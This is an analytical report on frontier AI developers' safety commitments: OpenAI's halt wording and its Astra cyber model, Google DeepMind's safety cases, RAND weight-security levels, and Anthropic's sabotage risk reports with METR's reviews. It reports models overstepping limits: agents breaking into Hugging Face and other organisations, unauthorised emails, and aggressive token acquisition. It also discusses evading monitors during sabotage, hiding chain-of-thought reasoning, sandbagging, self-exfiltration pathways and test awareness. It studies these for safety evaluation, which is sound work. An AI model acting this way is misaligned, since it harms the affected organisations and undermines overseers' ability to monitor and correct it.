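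It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has reached the High level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported in September that OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. That is close to the assistant in the definition of High. But the goal describes which tasks a system can do, while the High level depends on its effect on every researcher's output, so OpenAI could achieve the goal without declaring the level.

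OpenAI also went beyond its framework in the September post about self-improvement. It wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, and that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". Under the framework, OpenAI could end its own halt by specifying safeguards. The September condition would also give people outside the company a say, but OpenAI made it in a blog post and did not name a body to make the choice.

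### GPT-6 Astra as a test of the wording

OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is nearly identical for cybersecurity, where the company has had to address it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

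On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encryption of the weights. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet these controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, so that staff could interrupt risky actions.

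The halt was partial, and each piece of work could resume once it met the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August some Astra training and testing met them, while "a significant number of workloads" were still waiting. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, on the rule for the rest: however long it took to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

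Some of OpenAI's other work, including reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for success at tasks), had stopped because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates on which some of the work resumed.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's | After the July break-in | Two weeks later |
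| Astra activities that did not meet the new controls | 7 August | Case by case, as each met the controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, for a future version of Astra | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Before September | Still on hold on 1 September |

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for release. It therefore never classed Astra as Critical without also having safeguards it considered sufficient. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber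 tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

Whether OpenAI followed the wording of its framework depends on what counts as specifying a standard. If the controls of 7 August were the standard, OpenAI specified it the same day it raised the alarm, and the framework did not require it to stop all development. It did stop the work that did not meet those controls. OpenAI could also point out that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, although it had promised extra safeguards even for models that were only "forecasted to reach" that level.

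A stricter reader would expect the Critical standard to look like the High one, which takes up several pages of the 2025 framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but no revised edition appears to have come out before Astra did. On 18 August the company wrote only that it "will evolve" the document, and it set out its controls in blog posts instead. On this reading, OpenAI should have stopped some development but did not, since some of Astra's training and testing went on throughout August.

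OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's obligation in milder terms than "halt". It states that the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment", which is accurate but leaves out the row that applies to Critical models. So in practice, the promise to halt became a promise to proceed wherever safeguards were ready and otherwise wait.

Without a standard fixed in advance, outsiders also could not tell whether the safeguards passed. OpenAI mostly compared Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, and Sol refused 59%. In a simulation of the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but Sol was only at the High level, and being much safer than Sol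 does not show that a Critical model is safe enough.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the running notes in which a model reasons before it acts, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes did so while carrying out sabotage. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards that let work on Astra resume. A standard written beforehand might have set how often a monitor may fail before work has to stop.

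OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had imposed "great cost and delays" on its frontier research, and it estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. But much of the cost and delay followed from the Hugging Face incident, and it is hard to tell how much work OpenAI would have stopped because of the framework alone.

For a self-improving model, the same approach would probably give weaker protection. Isolation and encryption do not stop a model from doing research, so Heron could still speed up the development of its successor after OpenAI moved its work into secure environments. OpenAI says it worries that its oversight will fall behind. Monitoring would help with that, but the monitors would have to keep pace with the research.

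OpenAI has since added checks that do not depend on a threshold. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a model to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back. The review before internal use is well timed, because that is when automated research begins to bring benefits. However, OpenAI wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

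### Google DeepMind's levels and reviews

Google DeepMind published the first edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and the newest, version 3.1, in April 2026. The company organises the framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes measures against it.

The 2025 editions set two such levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. The automation level is a lower bar than Anthropic's current test, which is whether a model could replace the company's whole research staff.

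For these levels, Google DeepMind recommended stronger weight security than for most others. It used a scale from RAND, an American research institute. For acceleration it recommended level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders, and for automation level 4, which should stop most ordinary operations by the best-resourced states. Explaining the February 2025 edition, Google DeepMind (2025) described its recommendations as the minimum security that "the field of frontier AI should apply to such models". They are advice to the whole industry, much like those in Anthropic's 2026 policy. Google DeepMind added that its own security might exceed them in some respects, but it did not promise to stop if its security fell short.

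The safety case is a stronger commitment. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, the developer must argue that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve the argument before the model becomes generally available. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended this approach to "large-scale internal deployments" of models at advanced machine learning research levels, because these can also pose risk.

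If Heron belonged to Google DeepMind, researchers across the company could not start using it until the body approved its safety case. This is a conditional pause on internal use, which Anthropic's training pause of 2024 and 2025 did not cover. It is unclear whether OpenAI's halt does. But the review applies only to large-scale use, so a small team could work with Heron while the company was still preparing the safety case. The requirement also would not prevent the company from training a successor, because training is not deployment.

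Google DeepMind once addressed development more directly. Under the first edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, if a model triggered the early-warning tests before protections were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests. AGORA, a catalogue of AI policies, now marks that edition as defunct in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In version 3.1, the part on machine learning research has headings for security and deployment, but none for stopping development.

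That version also combines machine learning research and misalignment in one section, which makes sense if the main worry is a misaligned model that does the research. It adds "tracked" levels to help the company spot risks, including one for stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to escape oversight and understand its own circumstances. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new levels but found the governance section thin and criticised the company for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability. This matters most for safety cases, because the body that approves them is part of the company that wants to use the model.

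### The verbs compared

OpenAI promises to halt development of a self-improving model that reaches its Critical threshold until it has specified a Critical standard of safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides what that standard is. Below Critical, it requires safeguards, which for self-improvement means security controls. Google DeepMind promises not to release a self-improving model or use it internally at large scale without an approved safety case. It only recommends security levels, so a developer can fall short of them without breaking a promise.

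## Would the demand for stronger weight security ever hold a developer back?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all call for stronger security when a model can automate AI research. Whether that could stop a developer depends on which thieves the security must keep out. A company can put protection against criminals in place before it needs it, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Protection against a state that targets the company would probably take years, and a developer that had to wait for it would stop for that long. Anthropic made such protection a condition in March 2025 and withdrew that condition in February 2026, before any model had triggered it.

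### What a thief would get

Someone who steals a model that can help make a bioweapon gets expert advice, but still has to buy materials and do the laboratory work. Heron can do AI research itself, so a thief can put copies of it to work as soon as they have computers to run them on, and can first use them to build a better model than the stolen one. The number of copies depends on the thief's computing power, so a state or a large company would gain the most. The thief can also train away Heron's refusals, and the developer cannot monitor the stolen copies.

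### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at RAND, grades security into levels by the attackers each level should defeat. It identifies 38 kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Reaching a level therefore means that a given class of attacker will probably fail, whatever products the company has installed.

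| RAND level | Attackers who should usually fail | Closest rule or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets | None |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Google DeepMind's 2025 recommendation for models that accelerate AI research; Anthropic's ASL-3, except for sophisticated insiders |
| 4 | Leading states, in most of their standard operations | Google DeepMind's 2025 recommendation for models that automate AI research; Anthropic's current recommendation to the industry |
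| 5 | Leading states, in their top-priority operations | None |

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard requires defences that stop most thieves, including organised criminals. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned, many of which it already had. Employees would lose standing access to the weights and would need a colleague's approval for temporary access. Work computers would run only approved software. Security staff would collect logs in one place, plant fake weights as bait, hire outside experts to attempt break-ins and search the offices for hidden surveillance equipment.

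A company at RAND level 4 has to withstand the routine operations of the best-equipped intelligence services, which can exploit flaws nobody else knows about and recruit or coerce employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the result the company wants from developers at this level but gives little detail on how to achieve it. Anthropic's list of candidate research projects, archived in its *Previous goals* (2026), gives a better idea of what the strongest protection might involve. The list includes isolated networks with a few restricted remote connections, matching physical security, and a system in which even Anthropic's researchers would use models through an interface and never handle the weights.

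Level 4 may be too low by Anthropic's own reasoning. The company advises developers to prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Unless governments agree on such a regime, those attackers are the leading states. Level 4 should stop most of their standard operations, but not their top-priority ones. A model that does the work of a research laboratory could easily become a top priority.

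A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what succeeding at AI safety will involve, argued that AI systems need at least level 5 security once they make total AI research more than five times as productive. That is roughly the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold and well above the doubling in Anthropic's. Others would want level 5 once AI speeds up researchers' labour tenfold. Cotra guesses that a sustained doubling of progress takes about that much speedup. If that view and Cotra's guess are both right, level 5 is already needed at Anthropic's threshold.

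### The argument that security never causes a halt

A critic of Anthropic's early policy argued that its security conditions could not cause a real pause, because they were a checklist of things Anthropic already planned to do and could do whenever it wanted. The measures would cost money, the critic said, but they would never stop Anthropic from scaling when it wanted to. A defender replied that the measures had to be in place before Anthropic had an ASL-3 model, so if the model was ready first, the company would have to stop and wait. The defender conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause.

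Anthropic first had to meet the standard in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help someone make a biological or similar weapon. On 22 May it activated its ASL-3 protections and released the model, without announcing a pause. So far the critic was right, because Anthropic had finished the checklist by the time it needed it.

Defenders of the policy can count the same event as a success. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with getting many departments to work together on the ASL-3 protections. That is plausible, and the rule was meant to improve security. But a deadline that a company expects to meet does little to hold it back.

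On 14 May, eight days before the activation, Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. It called this a minor revision, and there is a reasonable case for making the change. Insiders are among the hardest thieves to stop because their jobs bring them close to the weights, and a company may prefer a standard it can honestly claim to meet. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have missed the old standard, so the change may not have prevented any delay. But it weakens the defender's argument about order, because a company running late can avoid the wait by changing the requirement.

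The exclusion of insiders is a bigger problem for automated research than for weapons. An AI agent that writes a company's code and runs its experiments works inside the company's systems, so a misaligned agent would be an insider. Anthropic now lists both employees and AI systems among the insiders it wants to monitor.

The 2025 security requirement had even less effect at the automation threshold. The lower of Anthropic's two levels required only ASL-3 security, which the company had just activated because of the weapons risk. If a model had crossed that level in June 2025, Anthropic would have needed no new security measures. The training pause for missing security could have taken effect only if Anthropic had let its existing protections lapse.

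### Why protection against states is harder

The checklist argument assumes that a company can buy everything on the list, which may be false for the highest security levels. Blockchain News reported that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgment that level 5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Researchers who helped write the RAND report call for a national effort to reach level 5 in a proposal published by IFP, a think tank in Washington. Engineers are still working out what a level 5 facility would need. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first revision of a standard for AI data centres, and it considers attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known.

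There is less evidence about level 4. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that stopping state attackers would take several years of planning. In May 2026 it wrote that its initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". A company might reach level 4 without isolating everything, so this doubt does not settle how long level 4 would take, but it suggests that money alone would not produce the strongest protection by the time Anthropic expected to need it.

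Strong security can also slow down the research it protects. Researchers test ideas by modifying models, installing outside software and moving data between machines, and AI agents do the same things faster. On an isolated network, many of these steps need permission or a workaround. Anthropic has built prototype environments mainly to measure how much productivity it would lose, but it gave no figure when it reported on them in October 2026. In August 2026, much of OpenAI's work on Astra had to wait for more secure environments.

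Suppose Heron's developer had promised to keep the model idle until it reached level 4, and that this took two years. A developer that proceeded with safeguards instead would have used Heron throughout and, at twice the usual pace, made about four years of ordinary progress. Under the earlier assumption that the safeguards took three months, the gap was only six months of ordinary progress.

A company with a commitment like this would either stop for a very long time or change the commitment. Anthropic changed its own in February 2026, partly because a developer acting alone might be unable to protect its weights from states. In doing so, it effectively admitted that the old requirement could have stopped it.

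### How far developers are from level 4

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers do not publish their RAND levels. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on what the companies report about themselves.

Anthropic's policy contains a strong hint that this demand would not hold the company back. Its table covers four capability thresholds. For two of them, basic weapons assistance and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, Anthropic writes that it expects to keep meeting its own recommendations to the industry. For the other two, novel biological or chemical weapons and automated research, it recommends security roughly at RAND level 4 but does not write that it expects to comply. For novel weapons, it plans protection "at least as strong as" ASL-3.

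Anthropic's roadmap supports the same conclusion. In February 2026 the company said its weights were highly protected against most attackers, but that it could not assure any specific level of effectiveness against future ones. Its main security goal is to substantially harden its internal systems, and it aims to make "a strong majority" of its listed improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

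The schedule now looks late. Anthropic thought its systems might automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have achieved most of its roadmap goals by then. According to the filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic had determined by 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold, almost eight months before the hardening is due. A gap like this might have required a halt under the 2025 policy, but it does not under the current one.

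Anthropic had meanwhile finished its two "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. For one, it built a small-scale model of how its work would run under extreme security and listed the controls it would need, but did not focus on the physical protections that would go with them. It had moved the first phase of this project from May to September 2026 so that staff could concentrate on the general hardening. The other project was a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which helps to detect tampering but does not prevent theft.

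Part of Anthropic's plan for the automation threshold is to complete "significant" projects of this kind. Arguably, it had already done so before it declared the threshold met, though it had mostly built prototypes. But it has started putting some of the controls into production and plans to run models in isolated environments soon.

Outsiders may learn more from the company's risk reports, which have to discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. Anthropic could therefore have to admit publicly that it falls short of level 4, and could then carry on. The policy also provides for a roughly annual third-party review, but that review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not how well they work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers share details of their security with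 a government agency on request, which would at least let someone outside the company check.

Security contributed to one delay in 2026, when Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run to January. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted time to improve "the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). So a developer may hold back for the sake of weight security, but Anthropic chose this delay and will judge for itself when to end it.

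### What secure weights leave exposed

Someone can use a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. For about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Similar access to an automated researcher would give intruders two weeks of its research labour.

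The results of the research can leak too. A company can lock away its weight files, but discoveries about how to build better models are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to steal such insights, some of which can be conveyed by a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and proposes a separate scale of five security levels for them. Even if Heron's developer reached level 4 for its weights, a rival could still steal the methods Heron had discovered and use them to speed up its own research.

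## What must an affirmative case about misalignment show, and can it fail?

Weight security keeps outsiders from taking a model, but it does not protect against a model that is itself dangerous. For that risk, a developer has to rely on argument as well as safeguards, and an affirmative case provides the argument. Clean test results are not enough to make the case, because the developer must also explain why its tests would have caught misalignment.

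Anthropic has published several arguments of this kind since October 2025 and concluded each time that the risk was low or very low. METR reviewed the first two and agreed with the conclusions but doubted parts of the reasoning. A reviewer can find a case inadequate, but this would not oblige Anthropic to stop using a model.

### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic wrote a practice affirmative case before any model had triggered its 2025 promise to produce one. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues introduced it in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and knew of no other leading developer that had produced a complete document of this kind. They called it a "risk report" because "affirmative case" might imply that Anthropic had shown the risk to be below a preset level, while they were only estimating its size.

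The pilot mainly concerned Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic (2025) drew largely on evidence from before 20 August 2025. Anthropic described nine pathways by which sabotage could set up a later catastrophe. A model could quietly put little effort into safety research, which researchers call sandbagging, or undermine a particular safety project. It could hide flaws in code or poison training data to help future misaligned models. It could leak material to harm the company, copy its own weights to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

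Anthropic estimated how strongly various factors reduced the risk from each pathway. It also made three claims that applied to every pathway. Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

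The first of these claims was bound to expire as models improved. By August 2026, it was no longer one of Anthropic's main claims.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from the alignment tests and answers from key employees. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden reasoning. A complicated plot might require a model to write out its plans, but METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory do much "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

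METR also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what result would have changed the conclusion.

Anthropic decided what to leave out of its public report. It removed details about how it trains models and filters their data, and asked METR to comment publicly on whether the cuts were justified. METR thought that on balance they were. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described some of the information it had withheld, and disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4. METR was unable to publish the company's answers to the checklist. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier problems in its report, so people who read only the final documents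 can't see much of the effect of METR's criticism.

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic planned to publish its February 2026 sabotage report on Opus 4.6 shortly after launching the model, so it did not have to persuade anyone with the public argument before the launch.

Anthropic's report, as quoted by NDTV, found that the model had in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, and that in internal pilot use it had aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which are credentials that give access to other systems. Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

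METR (2026) agreed with the rating but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was most concerned about Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal whether a model behaves badly. Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so there could be more. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

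That reassurance is available only after release. A developer that plans to keep a model for its own research cannot get it from the public. If the developer waits for uneventful internal use instead, it has to start the activity that the case is supposed to justify.

The February report also missed an incident that belonged in it, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic (2026) discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in January. The incident happened before the model's release, so METR's remark about public use still holds.

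### How the August 2026 argument adds up the risk

Anthropic restructured the argument for its August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to 15 July. The most capable models it covered were Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model slightly more capable overall.

The report treats misalignment as a property of a single computation inside a model. *Anthropic Risk Report* by thezvi (2026), a blogger who analyses AI developers' documents, quotes the definition, under which a computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have). A computation can meet this definition even if nobody can observe it, so Anthropic cannot show that a model contains no misalignment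 just by inspecting it. It has to argue from what it would expect to see if the model contained some.

Anthropic splits the expected harm from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It then adds up three kinds of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would show up across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in situations so narrow that training and testing could miss them. The table gives Anthropic's ratings.

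| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it does | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Anthropic rates chance and harm together as low | (see left) | Low |

As thezvi points out, the equation is true by definition, so it proves nothing until someone fills in the factors. Anthropic describes them in words and does not appear to have published probabilities.

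### Whether the models could hide misalignment

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine its oversight methods. Experimental evidence for this comes from tests in which the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving incriminating thoughts out of their notes, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively.

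Most of the other claims rely on the claim that models cannot hide severe misalignment. If that is true, then not having seen any is good evidence that there isn't any. Anthropic acknowledges that it might be wrong about this, and that many of its other claims would fail if it were.

The factors in the equation would also get worse together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of some severe misalignment and that safeguards would miss 30% of the harm. If the model turned out to be good at hiding, its clean record would be weaker evidence, so the chance might really be 1 in 50, and safeguards might miss 90% of the harm. Changing that one assumption would make the expected harm 60 times as large.

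thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but trusts the evidence less than Anthropic does, because a model that was good at hiding might also do badly on purpose in a test of hiding. The company's training practices are a further reason for doubt. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. A model graded this way may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, which makes the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. METR had asked about this kind of pressure in 2025.

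### Known misalignment

Anthropic's second claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It considers the examples it has seen concerning but not catastrophic, and attributes them to models trying too hard to complete their task. It has seen no sign of covert misalignment, but makes an exception for sandbagging, which is inherently hard to detect.

This claim has the most direct evidence because it concerns things that have happened. But when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The explanation that models were only overeager is also an interpretation. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that the incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, and later walked this back.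 Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, according to thezvi's summary of the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Misalignment that nobody has seen

The third claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. Anthropic gives four reasons for it:

- It trained earlier, less capable models in similar ways and saw nothing of the kind in them.
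- When its researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the results were not subtle, so staff would probably notice. Anthropic is less sure of this since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- It thinks a model is highly unlikely to behave well throughout training and then start behaving badly in use.
- Its alignment assessment gives a misaligned model many opportunities to reveal itself.

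The first reason is a track record, which holds only as long as new models resemble old ones. The second is an experimental result about deliberately misaligned models, which may differ from models that became misaligned by accident. The third is mostly judgement. thezvi accepts the overall claim but doubts that the fourth reason is as strong as Anthropic thinks.

Anthropic's fourth claim concerns context-dependent misalignment. The same reasons apply here with less force, since a problem that appears only in rare situations can escape both training and testing. Anthropic says it is less confident in this claim, but adds that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe and that current models are not capable enough. thezvi agrees that the expected harm is probably low, but sees little support for the claim beyond Anthropic's experience so far. He also points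 out that the rare situation might be one in which the model is confident it is not being tested, which would make this kind of misalignment at least as dangerous as the pervasive kind.

### Whether safeguards would catch it in time

The fifth claim is that Anthropic would probably prevent most of the harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic argues that a model trying to do harm would have to make several attempts, that many of them would take place where the company monitors, and that it would detect at least one and then fix the problem. The February 2026 risk report had listed some of this monitoring, including automated review of internal use of Anthropic's coding tool, checks on proposed code changes, general security monitoring and reports from outside users.

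Repeated attempts make detection more likely if the attempts are independent. If monitoring caught one attempt in ten, a model that made thirty independent attempts would escape notice only about 4% of the time. But thezvi objects that harmful behaviour might look like the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates, and reviewers would then overlook all thirty attempts for the same reason.

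There is also some evidence against the claim. In about 141,000 test runs, Claude may have had internet access that Anthropic did not intend. Anthropic searched the records of those runs only after the events at OpenAI prompted a review. Its first search found three break-ins and missed a fourth.

Anthropic is much less confident about pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. In its sixth claim, Anthropic says it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm, and it relies mainly on such misalignment being improbable. thezvi rejects even this weaker wording, arguing that misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown has already got past the safeguards.

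The two remaining claims cover what the equation leaves out, and both rest almost entirely on judgement. Anthropic's seventh claim is that its list of pathways, now reduced to eight, is good enough, because it has thought about what could go wrong and found nothing worse. thezvi finds the list useful but would trust it more if somebody had tested the safeguards against dangers that Anthropic had not thought of when designing them. He adds that the list assumes harm is intentional, but much of the damage in the OpenAI episode was incidental, including damage to the company's own training process. The eighth claim is that the risk from people or AI systems deliberately planting misalignment is low, because it would be hard to do undetected and few would have a motive.

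### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's first six claims implied that the covered risk was very low, so by its own reasoning it could have kept its earlier rating. It raised the rating to "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi noticed that the total could not have stayed at "very low" anyway, since Anthropic rated deliberately planted misalignment as "low" and a sum cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

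The change is evidence that events can move the rating, but it had no automatic consequence. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but kept it for internal use, where most of the pathways begin. thezvi suggested several possible reasons for not releasing it, including that it might be specialised for internal work or might speed up competitors.

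### What a test is worth when the model recognises it

Anthropic and METR both worry about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much it matters. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a well-behaved model always passes. If the tests catch nine misaligned models in ten, a clean published result lowers the chance to about 1%. If misaligned models often recognise the tests and behave well, so that the tests catch only three in ten, the same published result lowers it only to about 7%.

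Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment. thezvi thinks the damage may be greater, especially for dangerous models. A harmless model that recognises a test has no dangerous behaviour to conceal, so its awareness does little to weaken the evidence. The assessment's value depends on how often it catches dangerous models, which nobody can measure directly without having some. Researchers can estimate this rate by deliberately making models misaligned, which is why those experiments are important to the case.

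Anthropic also knows in advance what it will measure, and a company that watches a set of tests while training models may end up with models that do well on those tests. Anthropic's own report includes a review by Claude that raised a similar concern.

### What would make a case fail

Anthropic's policies and reports do not appear to set a numerical threshold. The company did not define the "acceptable levels" of risk in its 2025 promise, and it has not quantified the "strong argument" it now recommends to the industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concluded that the central principle of the 2026 policy is trust.

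It is reasonable not to require a numerical risk estimate, because nobody can measure the chance that a model has a kind of misalignment nobody has seen. Any figure would mostly be the developer's guesses in a more precise form, and a company that had to get below one in a million could adjust its guesses until the figure was low enough.

A case can have conditions for failure that aren't numerical. Anthropic supplied one by acknowledging how much depends on its claim about covert capabilities. Its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview assessed the same threat and discussed observations that could change Anthropic's assessment. But a model that became good at hiding might not produce the evidence that would refute the claim, and even if the evidence appeared, it would not by itself trigger a halt.

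A reviewer can also judge that a case fails. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that a different part of the February 2026 risk report, on automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's policy does not require it to do anything in response to such a verdict. If Heron's developer had the same policy and METR rejected its misalignment case in May, the developer could still be using Heron in June.

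No developer appears to have delayed a model because its misalignment case was weak. Opus 4 had been out for five months when Anthropic published the pilot, and Opus 4.6 for weeks when METR reviewed its report. The clearest delay in this period concerned a different risk. Amodei wrote, in a reply that thezvi reproduces, that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. The wait probably cost Anthropic a lot of money. But those safeguards protect against misuse by customers, and engineers can finish building them, while it is harder to say when an argument about misalignment is finished.

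### Whether outside criticism constrains more than a test score

Defenders of written cases can reply that a test score constrains a developer even less. A score doesn't show whether the test was any good, and a developer can replace a test that has become inconvenient. Once a developer has published its reasoning, outsiders can attack each step, and the developer has to answer their objections or visibly leave them unanswered in its next report.

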